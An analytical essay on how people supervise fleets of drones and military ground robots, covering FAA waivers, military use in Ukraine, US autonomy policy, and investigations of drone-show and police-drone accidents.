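An approval shows that a regulator accepted a safety argument under particular conditions. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026), the FAA's newest kind of waiver lets it set aside any regulation for a drone operation if the flights would not adversely affect safety, or would be as safe as the rule would have made them. An applicant can meet this standard by keeping drones low, away from people and equipped with parachutes, even if the pilot is slow to notice problems. The fourteen approvals for one pilot to fly four drones are therefore good evidence that the FAA considers the risk acceptable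 at low height, but weak evidence of how well a pilot can watch four drones.

They are also not 14 separate findings, because the later applicants used the same manufacturer's drones and the same general argument, and the FAA had made the process quicker. If the first assessment underestimated how often two drones need help at once, the others probably did too.

A clean safety record is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the dangerous combinations of problems are rare. Suppose police forces fly 10,000 drone hours, with each pilot supervising four drones at once. If each drone needs urgent help once every 200 hours, the record will contain about 50 problems. Suppose each problem takes the pilot two minutes. The other three drones fly for a total of six minutes in that time, so the chance that another needs urgent help is 1 in 2,000. The expected number of double problems in the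 record is therefore 0.025. The forces would have to fly 400,000 drone hours to expect one, and until then their record would contain almost no evidence of how pilots cope when two drones need help at once. Wind or a network failure would produce double problems sooner, but they would all happen in one place on one afternoon.

Crash counts also don't show how much people contribute to safety. Two companies could each make 100,000 flights without a crash, even though people had to step in ten times at the first and 1,000 times at the second. If one intervention in 1,000 fails and causes a crash, the first company would expect one crash per ten million flights and the second one per 100,000. The second would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing its first 100,000 flights without a crash, so the two could have the same crash record even though only the first could safely double the number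 of drones per person.

Part 108 would provide some of the missing information. According to the FAA's summary, operators would report flight hours, unplanned landings, lost control or communication, failures of traffic services, and any damage above $500. These reports would cover many of the failures, but not the occasions when a coordinator stepped in and no incident followed, or the alerts that nobody answered until the software had solved the problem.

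Companies would have to record each flight's date, time, duration and assigned staff anyway. An inspector could use overlapping flights in those records to work out how many aircraft each coordinator had at any moment, then compare the rate of unplanned landings at five aircraft with the rate at 20. Companies are likely to give people more aircraft in good weather, which could make higher ratios look safer than they are. Still, the comparison would test a ratio using real shifts, which has not been done publicly for any approval.

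AOPA (2025), the main US association of private pilots, and other aviation groups jointly asked the FAA to publish the data on drone operations and incidents behind the proposal. According to DroneXL, Pilot Institute objected that the required reports would measure activity more than risk, and recommended adding voluntary reports like those NASA already collects from airline crews. These could include near misses, which a company has little reason to report to the agency that approves its ratio.

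The NASA-sponsored m:N Working Group, whose members come from government, industry and universities, needs the same data for its planned simulation of crews that have to step in at different rates.

An operator's workload depends heavily on that rate. Suppose one person supervises 20 aircraft and each intervention takes two minutes. If each aircraft needs help about once an hour, the person is busy about 70 per cent of the time, the level at which performance tends to drop. If each needs help once in ten hours, the person is busy 7 per cent of the time, and boredom is the larger danger. The simulation can find the rate at which any crew would reach 70 per cent. Only the companies know which of these rates is closer to that of their own fleets, and nothing in the existing waivers or the FAA's summary of Part 108 would require them to publish it.

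## Military drones and robots in use

At the front in Ukraine, even the smallest drone can need six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article in The Straits Times. By comparison, one police pilot in Las Vegas may oversee four drones. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it takes three to six people to carry out one strike with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its live camera. Each drone has a pilot, while an operator watches the sensors and looks for jamming, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to strike.

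### The jobs behind one machine

An unarmed scout drone needs nobody to approve a strike, but it still needs people for most of the other work. The table shows a plausible way to divide that work into jobs for a scout drone and for a ground robot that carries supplies or wounded soldiers. One soldier in a small unit may do several of these jobs.

| Job | Reconnaissance drone | Supply or evacuation robot | Effect of more autonomy |
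|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot or driver | Flies by live video | Steers around mud, craters and wreckage | Removes most of the steering |
| Navigator | Uses landmarks when satellite positioning fails | Picks a track, often with video from a drone overhead | Removes route-following; a person still decides which risks to take |
| Camera operator | Searches the video | Watches for mines and hostile drones | Removes some searching; adds alerts to check |
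| Relay operator | Keeps the radio link working | Does the same with a radio or satellite terminal | Makes a constant link less necessary |
| Technician | Changes batteries and makes repairs | Charges, loads and repairs the robot | Changes little; the work stays near the front |
| Planner | Chooses the area and coordinates with other units | Arranges the route, the time and the meeting point | Lets one planner in the rear serve several machines |

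Better software removes parts of several jobs and few whole ones, so it may save only one or two people.

Autonomy also creates work for people, who must load maps and limits before each mission, check what the software has marked, and work out after a failure whether the machine or its instructions were at fault. Robots create other work whether or not they are autonomous. Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* describes soldiers from an airborne brigade going into dangerous ground near Pokrovsk to fetch broken machines. Using a robot to save a driver a trip to the front can therefore lead to a riskier trip on foot to recover it.

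A ground robot may also need a drone crew. On 25 April 2026, a Ukrainian unit sent a robot to collect a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of the fighting near Lyman, while a reconnaissance drone flew overhead. According to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026), the robot carried a blanket on which an operator had painted "Grandma, get on!" Based on the table, using both machines to collect one passenger involved up to twelve jobs, although one planner could serve both.

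Watching a robot on a long mission takes many drone flights. Dagens cites a Ukrainian report of a robot evacuation near Pokrovsk that lasted around seven hours. If a small drone can stay over the robot for 20 minutes before its battery runs low, watching the whole journey takes about 21 flights, each needing a charged battery.

### Supply, evacuation and mine clearance

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about 1,000 a day, compared with 7,511 in January. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* reports these Defense Ministry figures and says the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points to spend on equipment. The total therefore relies on reports from units that benefit from logging successes, and it excludes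 failed missions.

*Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that robots sent to evacuate wounded soldiers come under attack from Russian FPV drones and artillery. If three robots broke down and a fourth brought the soldier back, the points system could record one success.

The Russian side publishes how many Ukrainian robots it destroys, but not how many trips those robots make. In TASS's *Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov*, a Russian commander says that drone crews from one division destroyed more than 60 supply robots in November. TASS is a state news agency, and the commander has as much reason to report a high number as Ukrainian units do. Even if the number is right, it doesn't show the loss rate, which also depends on the number of trips. Sixty losses would be one per ten trips if the robots had made 600 trips in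 that area, and one per hundred if they had made 6,000.

Near Kostyantynivka, a robot brought supplies to a wounded Ukrainian soldier who was hiding with two prisoners. Dagens reports that Russian forces noticed the movement and attacked, killing one prisoner and damaging the robot's wheels. A second robot and an evacuation group later brought the two survivors out. Using a robot kept its driver out of danger at the soldier's position, but the people it was sent to help were still at risk. Their safety probably depended more on when the planner sent the robot than on how well anyone steered it.

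Robots often cover only the most exposed part of an evacuation. In the seven-hour mission, the robot took two injured soldiers to a meeting point, where an armoured vehicle collected them. The crews had to agree on a time and place, because if the robot had arrived early, the soldiers would have had to wait in the open.

In one day in April, a medical battalion used two robots to carry out six evacuations, driving them about 300 kilometres in total, according to Defense News. At an average of 15 kilometres an hour, each robot would have been driven for about ten hours. One driver per robot would be a small crew for that much work, even before adding time for loading casualties, waiting and avoiding drones.

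Ukraine's General Staff says robotic platforms have cut personnel casualties by up to 30 per cent. "Up to" makes the claim hard to test, but a reduction is plausible because robots can deliver supplies without putting a driver on the road. A fair estimate would subtract soldiers hurt while recovering robots from the casualties avoided.

Evidence on mine clearance is thinner. The Kyiv Independent lists it among the robots' tasks, but the ministry does not count it separately in its total. The number of clearance missions would be a poor measure of success, because the safety of people who later use the track depends on how many mines the robot missed.

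### Losing the link

In February 2026, Russian forces lost the connection to many of their robots when SpaceX restricted its Starlink satellite internet service to terminals on an approved list. This shut out thousands of terminals that Russia had obtained through intermediaries. Drivers had used Starlink to steer supply robots from miles away. WSFL-TV's *Elon Musk flipped a switch* reports that without it the robots stopped, and soldiers went in their place. Reporter.gr's *Η Ουκρανία περνά ξαφνικά στην επίθεση, με τη βοήθεια του Ίλον Μασκ*, a Greek article based largely on Ukrainian soldiers' accounts, adds that Russian commanders lost their live video and that ground robots became much less useful.

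The failure also made the relay operator's job more dangerous. Ukrainian drones could easily find the Russian technicians who climbed towers to set up replacement relays. Other soldiers kept restarting their terminals, which helped the Ukrainians locate these soldiers.

A second, independent link or software that could finish the trip might have helped. More supervisors would have made no difference, because none of them could have reached the robots.

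What a robot should do when it loses contact depends on what it is carrying. A robot carrying ammunition can stop, though the delivery and perhaps the robot will be lost. If it stops in the open with a wounded soldier aboard, the soldier becomes a target. It could drive on to the meeting point, but the armoured vehicle it was due to meet may have moved, or it could turn back over ground that drones are now watching. Somebody has to choose between these options before the robot leaves.

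### What jamming leaves to the supervisor

A jammer drowns out a signal at the receiver. The machine receives commands, often close to the enemy, while the crew receives video farther back. Jamming near the front can therefore block the commands but not the video, so a supervisor may see a robot take a wrong turn and be unable to stop it.

| What fails | What the machine has to do by itself | What the supervisor loses |
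|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Work out where it is from cameras or wheel movement | A reliable position on the map |
| Commands to the machine | Steer, avoid obstacles, and continue, wait or turn back | The ability to stop or redirect it |
| Video and status reports | Recognise hazards and store what it sees | Any view of what it is doing |
| All of these | Finish or abandon the task within its limits | Everything except the limits set before launch |

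Two of the usual oversight roles, approving actions and vetoing them, stop working when commands cannot get through. A machine that needs approval keeps waiting, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead because it cannot tell a blocked veto from consent. Designers can reduce the second problem by making the machine confirm that its link works before it treats silence as permission, but if it waits whenever the link is down, it gets stuck like a machine that needs approval.

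The two remaining human roles are setting limits beforehand and reviewing records afterwards. Review is weaker in military use than in civil work because a robot's log is usually lost when the robot is destroyed. Most surviving records come from machines that returned, so a crew that learned only from them would see too few of the worst mistakes.

Rickli and colleagues write that two of the main military reasons for autonomy are to let systems survive without communications and to relieve overloaded operators. They also call AI-based systems brittle, meaning that they can fail in surprising ways and that an enemy can deceive them. Jamming therefore leaves decisions to the software when the enemy is trying hardest to deceive it and nobody can correct it.

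According to CSIS, nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone under these conditions, though software that helps with navigation or target recognition is routine in Ukraine. Some drones coordinate without radio. The Straits Times describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose wings are coloured differently on each drone so that it can follow the one ahead. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may move ahead of its place in line and take its followers with it. A supervisor without a link to the drones would not see this happen and could not put them back in order.

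Another way to counter jamming is to keep the pilot connected by cable. *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) mentions drones in Ukraine that trail fibre-optic cables. Radio jamming does not affect a cable, so the pilot keeps both the video and the controls. But a cable limits range, can snag or break, and does not reduce the number of crew needed.

The problem is more serious when the machine carries a person. *Ukraine Tests First Aerial Drone Designed to Evacuate Wounded Soldiers*, from the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes the StarGate drone as able to lift 150 kilograms, fly 15 kilometres one way and operate despite jamming. If the last claim is right, software may at times fly a wounded passenger whom nobody on the ground can see or redirect. A normal landing is also harder to abandon safely than a supply drop.

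### One operator and several machines

Ukraine's president announced the production of 50,000 ground robots in 2026. If 10,000 of them worked at once with three people each, they would need 30,000 people. Having one operator control several machines would reduce that number, and developers in Ukraine, the United States and China say their systems make this possible.

Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, flies small drones to an area the crew has chosen. The drones circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the pilot gives them a target. Suppose a pilot flying by hand spends ten minutes reaching the area and five minutes working there. If the drones made the journey alone, each would take five minutes of the pilot's time instead of 15, so the pilot could handle three times as many, still one at a time. A scout drone could save its crew the same journey, but this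 would be a smaller share of their time, because most of a scout's work begins on arrival.

Another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, had one operator control a scout and two bombers in what The Straits Times calls its first reported success. The operator searched with the scout and the other two drones attacked automatically, so controlling the group took less attention than flying three separate aircraft would have. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25. For now, radio networks may limit the size of these groups before the operator's attention does. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because the networks that let many drones share data are hard to scale up.

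The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wants software that works with many manufacturers' machines. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator would let one operator direct a mixed fleet on land, at sea and in the air. The department launched a competition for the software in January 2026 and announced progress on 19 November. In Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), an official says the programme is building capabilities that "cut operator workload", but the announcement includes no workload measurements. The department has promised to publish the results when the competition ends.

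The largest reported number of drones per operator comes from China. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes a state television report on Atlas, in which one command vehicle manages up to 96 drones and a single person supposedly controls the fleet. Each launch vehicle holds 48 drones, so 96 is the capacity of two launchers and doesn't show how many drones one person can follow. A separate vehicle handles support and maintenance, which suggests that the system needs more people than the one at the controls.

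| System | Claim | Who makes it | Workload measurement published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika | Drones fly to an area and wait there for orders | The manufacturer; one soldier vouches for the results | None |
| Swarmer | One operator with three drones; tests with up to 25 | The manufacturer for the tests; press reports for the group of three | None |
| Orchestrator | One operator with a mixed fleet | The US Department of Defense | None; results still to come |
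| Atlas | Up to 96 drones from one command vehicle | Chinese state television | None |

These claims could all be true, since the OFFSET commanders directed dozens of real vehicles, but in that exercise researchers measured workload and a ground crew changed the batteries. A convincing trial of the Orchestrator would count everyone involved, record how long the operator took to notice a fault, and jam communications with part of the fleet. Jamming is harder to handle with a mixed fleet than a uniform one, because a drone that loses contact can return, a ground robot may stop and a boat may drift, and the operator has to remember how each machine responds.

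### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update, so the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still applies.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not mean manual control. A person has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not approve every shot. The directive also sets more specific requirements:

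- Developers must test the system in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The system must keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. They also need clear feedback on its status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

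A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, and the law now requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

The directive covers non-lethal weapons but not unarmed platforms. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, gives the example of a surveillance drone that carries no weapons in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

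| Machine | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scout drone, however autonomous | No | No |
| Supply, evacuation or mine-clearing robot without a weapon | No | No |
| Robot that can fire non-lethal rounds only at targets its operator selects | Yes | No |
| Robot that selects people by itself and fires non-lethal rounds at them | Yes | Yes |
| System that by itself disables equipment by non-lethal means, without physical force | Yes | No |

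Whether the directive covers a machine depends on what the machine carries. Adding an automatically aimed gun to a supply robot brings the robot under the directive, but adding a better camera does not, even if an artillery unit uses the pictures.

In Australian air-power doctrine, as Visser describes it, senior commanders set the direction and crews carry it out locally. Crews share an understanding of the commander's intent, so they can continue when communications fail. Visser, who writes from within the Australian Defence Force, argues that a person in the loop should remain the final decision-maker, in line with doctrine. The US directive does not require this. Because the Australian doctrine starts from command instead of equipment, it gives no obvious reason to exempt unarmed aircraft. It is harder to apply to a machine that has lost contact, because a crew can reinterpret an order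 when the situation changes, while software has only the goals and limits that someone gave it.

### Oversight of unarmed machines

The case for lighter oversight of unarmed machines is persuasive for robots that only haul supplies. Such a robot may lose its load if it misreads its surroundings, but it cannot shoot anyone. Checks can also slow the work, and a soldier may have to carry the load while the robot waits for approval. Senior officials who reviewed every new wheel or route planner would have less time to review weapons.

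This argument is less persuasive for unarmed machines whose mistakes can directly injure or kill people. An evacuation robot can strand its passenger, and a mine-clearing robot can miss a mine in a track that soldiers then use.

Reconnaissance drones raise a different difficulty, because other people act on their reports. In one of Visser's hypothetical missions, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, the MQ-4C Triton, and a crewed aircraft watch a group of islands. When hostile ships appear and scatter, the Triton changes its own sensor priorities, and the crewed aircraft combines information from several sources and tags ships for further attention. The mission commander checks the result and decides whether to send it up the chain of command for a strike. Any strike force then receives a target based on machine-generated information and validated by a person.

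The commander in this example has the authority to ask for more information before recommending anything. But the Triton's software has already selected which ships to examine closely, and the commander cannot judge pictures the drone never took. Suppose the software tags 100 ships as hostile and is wrong about ten. If the commander catches six of those mistakes, four still reach the people planning the strike. A second report helps only if its errors are independent of the first report's. Two drones running the same software may both mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat, and their agreement could make the commander more confident without making the report more accurate.

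CSIS wants the directive to cover targeting software as well as the drones and missiles it commands. Its proposed definition includes any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would still exclude a scout drone that reports to a person. Yet CSIS also says the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which describes many scout drones. The choice of wording would determine whether the directive covers a large part of military reconnaissance. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead.

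An unarmed drone's report can still lead to harm, but a full weapons review for every camera drone would be excessive. A narrower rule could cover only reports that may support a decision about force. It would require each report to keep the original picture, the time, the uncertainty in the position and the version of the software that made the identification. The commander could then check the report, and investigators could trace a mistake that affected several drones.

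The Pentagon's broader AI ethics principles call for auditable methods and a way to switch off systems that misbehave, and a 2021 memo encourages monitoring while systems are in use. Putting them into practice is harder. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey in which the US Government Accountability Office questioned officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, which included surveillance as well as weapons. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the memo, but three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

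## Accident investigations

After a serious drone accident, investigators can recover flight logs, interview the crew and copy whatever was on the control screen. The crew of a 2023 drone light show in Melbourne had also recorded that screen and their own voices, starting 50 minutes before launch. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), can therefore compare what the software displayed with what the crew said, often to the second.

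### Melbourne, 14 July 2023

A pilot in command and a copilot launched 500 small drones from a wharf for a show over Victoria Harbour. Each drone flew its own programmed path, about 1.5 metres from its neighbours, and had no sensors for avoiding them. Software controlled all steering and timing. During the flight, the pilot's role was to monitor the swarm and stop it if necessary, because it would otherwise move out over the water automatically.

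| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot orders the launch, and a ten-second countdown begins |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones show errors, 15 seconds after the first take-off |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot calls out more than 50 position errors |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones may fall on them |
| About 18:31:10 | Another 78 drones have shown errors |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts moving towards the show area |
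| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others |
| 18:31:36 | The copilot says to pause the show |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot's first hold command fails because no drones are selected |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every connected drone |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The control computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| 18:40 | The last working drone returns |

The harbour took 427 drones, of which divers recovered 236. Nobody was hurt.

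Within 45 seconds of take-off, 123 drones had shown errors. If each had needed 30 seconds of the pilot's attention, as in the earlier examples, the total would have been 3,690 seconds, and clearing them all in those 45 seconds would have taken 82 pilots. The queueing model assumes independent faults, but here the wind was pushing all of the drones at once, so only a command to the whole group could have helped.

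The screen made this hard to see. It gave each affected drone its own box, coloured by urgency. Every error that investigators could read in the first seconds meant "out of position", which the software coloured blue, meaning the pilot should monitor the drone and step in only if it kept drifting farther away. A single line showing that a quarter of the fleet was out of position would have been more useful than 123 boxes.

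The drones' wind limit was 8 metres per second (29 kilometres per hour). The drones estimated the wind speed from their own tilt and motor speed, and the control screen displayed the highest estimate in its top right corner. That figure passed the limit while the swarm was still above the wharf, and reached 67 kilometres per hour 40 seconds into the move over the harbour. No alarm sounded, and neither pilot knew the readout existed. Both said afterwards that they would have ended the show if they had seen that the wind was over the limit.

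The mistake with the first hold command caused a delay of only five seconds and probably mattered little. According to the manufacturer's analysis, drones that received the second command ran their motors at full power and tilted as far as 53 degrees, but still could not hold position. They sank into the water while the screen showed them as holding.

The pilot's best chance to intervene came earlier, in the 29 seconds between the copilot's warning at 18:30:42 and the start of the move at 18:31:11, when the drones were still over the launch site. Ordering them all to land would probably have broken some and endangered people on the wharf, but it might have kept most of them out of the harbour. To give that order, the pilot would have had to recognise from scattered position errors that the wind was too strong for the whole fleet, and accept the certain loss of the show.

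### Why the crew launched

A test flight would have given the crew far more time. Five weeks earlier, the company had added an option to its wind plan that allowed the pilot to send up one drone to measure conditions at show height. The ATSB considers it highly likely that this drone would have met the same wind as the swarm. But the company had not added the option to its crews' checklists, and the pilot did not know about it.

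The crew already knew that wind could be a problem, because it had forced them to cut a ten-drone rehearsal to a brief hover the night before. At 17:54 on the day of the show, the pilot mentioned several gusts of 29 kilometres per hour and said the drones' threshold was 24 to 25, which was lower than the actual limit. The crew expected the wind to ease, although the aviation forecast for an airport 11 kilometres away predicted gusts of 52 kilometres per hour until 10 p.m. The last reading, at 18:17, was 26 kilometres per hour at ground level. The pilot said conditions could be worse at show height, and the copilot replied that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock.

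Nobody measured the wind again in the remaining 13 minutes. A checklist called for a reading every five minutes during the last half hour, "if the pilot has capacity". That condition meant busier pilots would take fewer readings, and this pilot was very busy. A boat's mast stood in the swarm's path, so the pilot had to move the show, which they had never done. They phoned a colleague for help, waited for a call back, and spent 18 of the last 30 minutes on a job that the ATSB estimates would take someone familiar with it about five minutes. Radio calls about closing the river and letting guests through then interrupted the pre-flight checklist.

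The copilot should have handled most of those calls, but had flown only one show in the previous six months and felt rusty. The copilot was also the company's chief remote pilot, and so outranked the pilot in command. Because staff had left, the pilot was also dealing with the client. The harbour authority had allowed a 15-minute closure for the ten-minute show and refused a later slot. The new chief executive had travelled to watch, and the company had never cancelled a show because of wind. At the last item on the checklist, the copilot asked how confident the pilot was. The pilot answered "terrified", the copilot said the wind had died down, and they launched.

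This pilot had never learned about the wind display, whereas Bainbridge worried that supervisors would lose skills they no longer used. The display came with a new version of the control software in April 2023. The company gave no formal training on the new version, and the pilot's next proficiency check was not due until October 2024. At least one colleague knew about the display, but the company had no way of finding out who did.

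The company made several changes after the accident:

- Two pilots approved by the aviation regulator to fly several drones at once now operate every show.
- A single drone measures the wind at show height before launch.
- The launch sequence has several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue.
- Outsiders may not interrupt the crew during the critical stages before launch.
- Pilots have a document describing every software feature they could identify.

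The ATSB also asked the company to make sure its pilots understand each future software update. It recommended that the manufacturer, Damoda, add a wind alarm. Damoda had said this was possible but had not committed to it by the time of the report.

### Orlando, 21 December 2024

Before the Orlando accident, the company Sky Elements had set out 500 drones beside Lake Eola for a holiday show. Software again did the flying, and the pilot's work was mostly to enter the right settings beforehand and decide whether to launch. Wind apparently played no part in the accident. An airport about four kilometres away recorded a wind speed of 11 kilometres per hour and a clear sky.

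The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account, gives the main findings. The pilot had put the centre of the show about five metres from the correct position, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The misalignment brought the show 18 metres closer to the audience.

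The drones' paths crossed during take-off, and several collided. One fell towards the crowd and struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the boy needed open-heart surgery. The drone had been in the air for less than a minute and had climbed to 42 metres. It was travelling at about 72 kilometres per hour when it hit him. A free fall from that height takes three seconds, so once the drone began to descend, the pilot had almost no time to identify it and respond.

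The software's geofence, a boundary that triggers an automatic response when a drone crosses it, was also set wrongly. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced the buffer between its shows and the geofence from five metres to one, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value, so a stray drone could go farther before crossing the boundary.

NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a warning of trouble before the launch, when about five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the network, restarted the whole fleet five minutes before the show and removed two drones that still had problems. Everything else showed green. The report also says the crew had never sent the file containing the final flight paths. Operators can easily mistake a green light, which confirms that a drone is ready to fly, for confirmation that it has the right instructions.

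The pilot, who had worked on about 300 shows, let the show continue after the collisions. He judged that pausing it and recovering drones in mid-air would be more dangerous, and the remaining drones finished the show and landed safely. Their safe landing is only weak evidence that he was right, because nobody knows how a pause would have gone. But continuing is a reasonable decision when the only group commands available could cause more collisions. He later told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the accident.

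Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to check the settings. It now requires two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists, an independent check of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The FAA (2026) took a similar approach in a waiver that allows another applicant to fly shows with up to 1,000 drones. The waiver requires a second certified crew member who assists the pilot in all duties and whose agreement the pilot needs.

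A second person improves safety only if they check independently. The Melbourne pilot also had a copilot, who encouraged him or her to launch despite the pilot's doubts. It would be better for the second person to measure the show's position and heading at the site before seeing the pilot's figures, and then compare the two sets.

### Failures that leave only seconds

A British police drone accident in 2026 shows that a warning does not always enable a pilot to prevent a crash. UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026) describes the findings of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The drone, which weighed more than seven kilograms, was searching for suspects when one of its folding motor arms gave way, 116 metres up and 355 metres from the pilot. The pilot's controller displayed an instruction to land and check the arms, and the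 pilot started bringing the drone back. Nine seconds later, more warnings appeared, including an instruction to make a forced landing, and the drone spun out of control and hit a residential street without injuring anyone.

Automation kept this drone stable and detected the fault, but the pilot had to choose where to land. The drone would have had to fly at 142 kilometres per hour to reach the pilot in nine seconds, and descending vertically at five metres per second would have taken 23 seconds. The pilot could have prevented the accident only by checking before take-off that the collar holding the arm was locked, and the force's checklist did not include that check before each flight. The AAIB had investigated three similar failures of the same model in 2021.

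The AAIB also investigated a drone that left a 540-drone swarm in Durham in March 2025. It was the same model that Sky Elements had flown in Orlando. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, caused errors in the drone's estimates of its position and height, and it climbed to 196 metres. Its motors cut out automatically because it was outside the geofence, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the safety area. The automatic protection worked as designed but still dropped the drone where spectators could have been standing. A crew can plan for this by allowing for a fall from much higher than the show, but a person watching 540 drones has little chance of stopping one that strays.

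### Two mistakes about landing

Automatic landing depends on software correctly detecting whether the aircraft is on the ground. In June 2018, a British Army Watchkeeper, an unarmed surveillance drone, was landing itself at an airfield in west Wales. The Ministry of Defence's service inquiry found that the drone's software did not register the touchdown in time, abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The pilot, who had seen the aircraft veer onto the grass, cut the engine, but by then it was in the air again, and it crashed into trees.

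The crew was monitoring the landing and could override it, which the pilot did by cutting the engine. That would have been right if the drone had been rolling off the runway, but it was wrong because the drone had started to climb. To avoid the mistake, the pilot needed to know within a few seconds that the software had switched from landing to climbing. This is a fast version of the out-of-the-loop problem, because the pilot was watching the aircraft closely but could not see what it was about to do.

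Two Amazon delivery drones crashed at a test site in Oregon in December 2024. According to NTSB records that became public in 2025, faulty readings from a laser sensor in rain led the software to register a landing while the drones were still high in the air, and it shut off their motors. The software controlled the whole flight, including when to stop the propellers, and nobody could have restarted them in time. People could act only before take-off, by grounding the drones in rain, or after the first crash, by stopping other flights. An independent sensor that detects contact with the ground would protect against this error far better than a more attentive supervisor.

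### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over what happened. She compares this person to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator, by taking the blame, protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which public accounts focused more on operators' errors than on the systems that had shaped them.

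The Orlando findings partly fit this pattern. WDBO reports that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site. The lack of an independent check is listed among the other findings, although it explains why one person's mistake could endanger the audience. Sky Elements responded that the crew had not followed established procedures that night.

ATSB explicitly avoids assigning blame, and its account of the Melbourne crew is sympathetic, but five of the seven contributing factors it lists concern what the crew did, knew or felt. The other two describe the wind. ATSB put the missing alarm, the lack of training and the outdated procedures in a second list, for factors that increased the risk but that it could not show had contributed to the accident.

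This division follows from how ATSB tests for a cause. It is much easier to show that a different decision by the pilot would have prevented the accident than that better training a few months earlier would have, because the pilot's decision came last. ATSB reasons that a wind alarm would have had to alert the crew to both the readout and the excessive wind, and that nobody can know whether it would have. That seems too cautious, because the software already used pop-up messages that pilots had to acknowledge, and the crew could have understood one reading "wind above limit" without knowing about the readout in the corner.

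The usual reply to Elish is that crews do sometimes break rules, and a theory that always shifts blame away from them would excuse this. The Melbourne pilot raised the show to 126 metres to clear the mast, knowing that the limit was 120. The colleague on the phone said that taller buildings nearby made this acceptable. The pilot also left an estimated 47 to 54 metres between the show and a public jetty, when the rules required at least 70. The ATSB calculates that more than 100 metres was needed in the wind that night. These breaches did not cause the accident, but they could have led to people being injured when the drones were lost.

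CHIRP, a British aviation safety reporting programme, describes a less clear-cut case. A drone at an English airfield could not get a satellite position, so its crew could not set a geofence. The pilot decided to fly anyway because the crew had several other ways to end the flight. The decision was deliberate, and the machine did not force it on the crew.

Elish's argument is most convincing when another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same thing, though it doesn't require operators to be blameless. Almost any police pilot who followed the Nottinghamshire checklist could have taken off with a loose collar. The Melbourne height breach is harder to excuse because the pilot recognised it at the time. But a second company pilot approved it, which suggests that the company also had a problem with how its pilots treated limits, and disciplining one person would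 not have fixed that.

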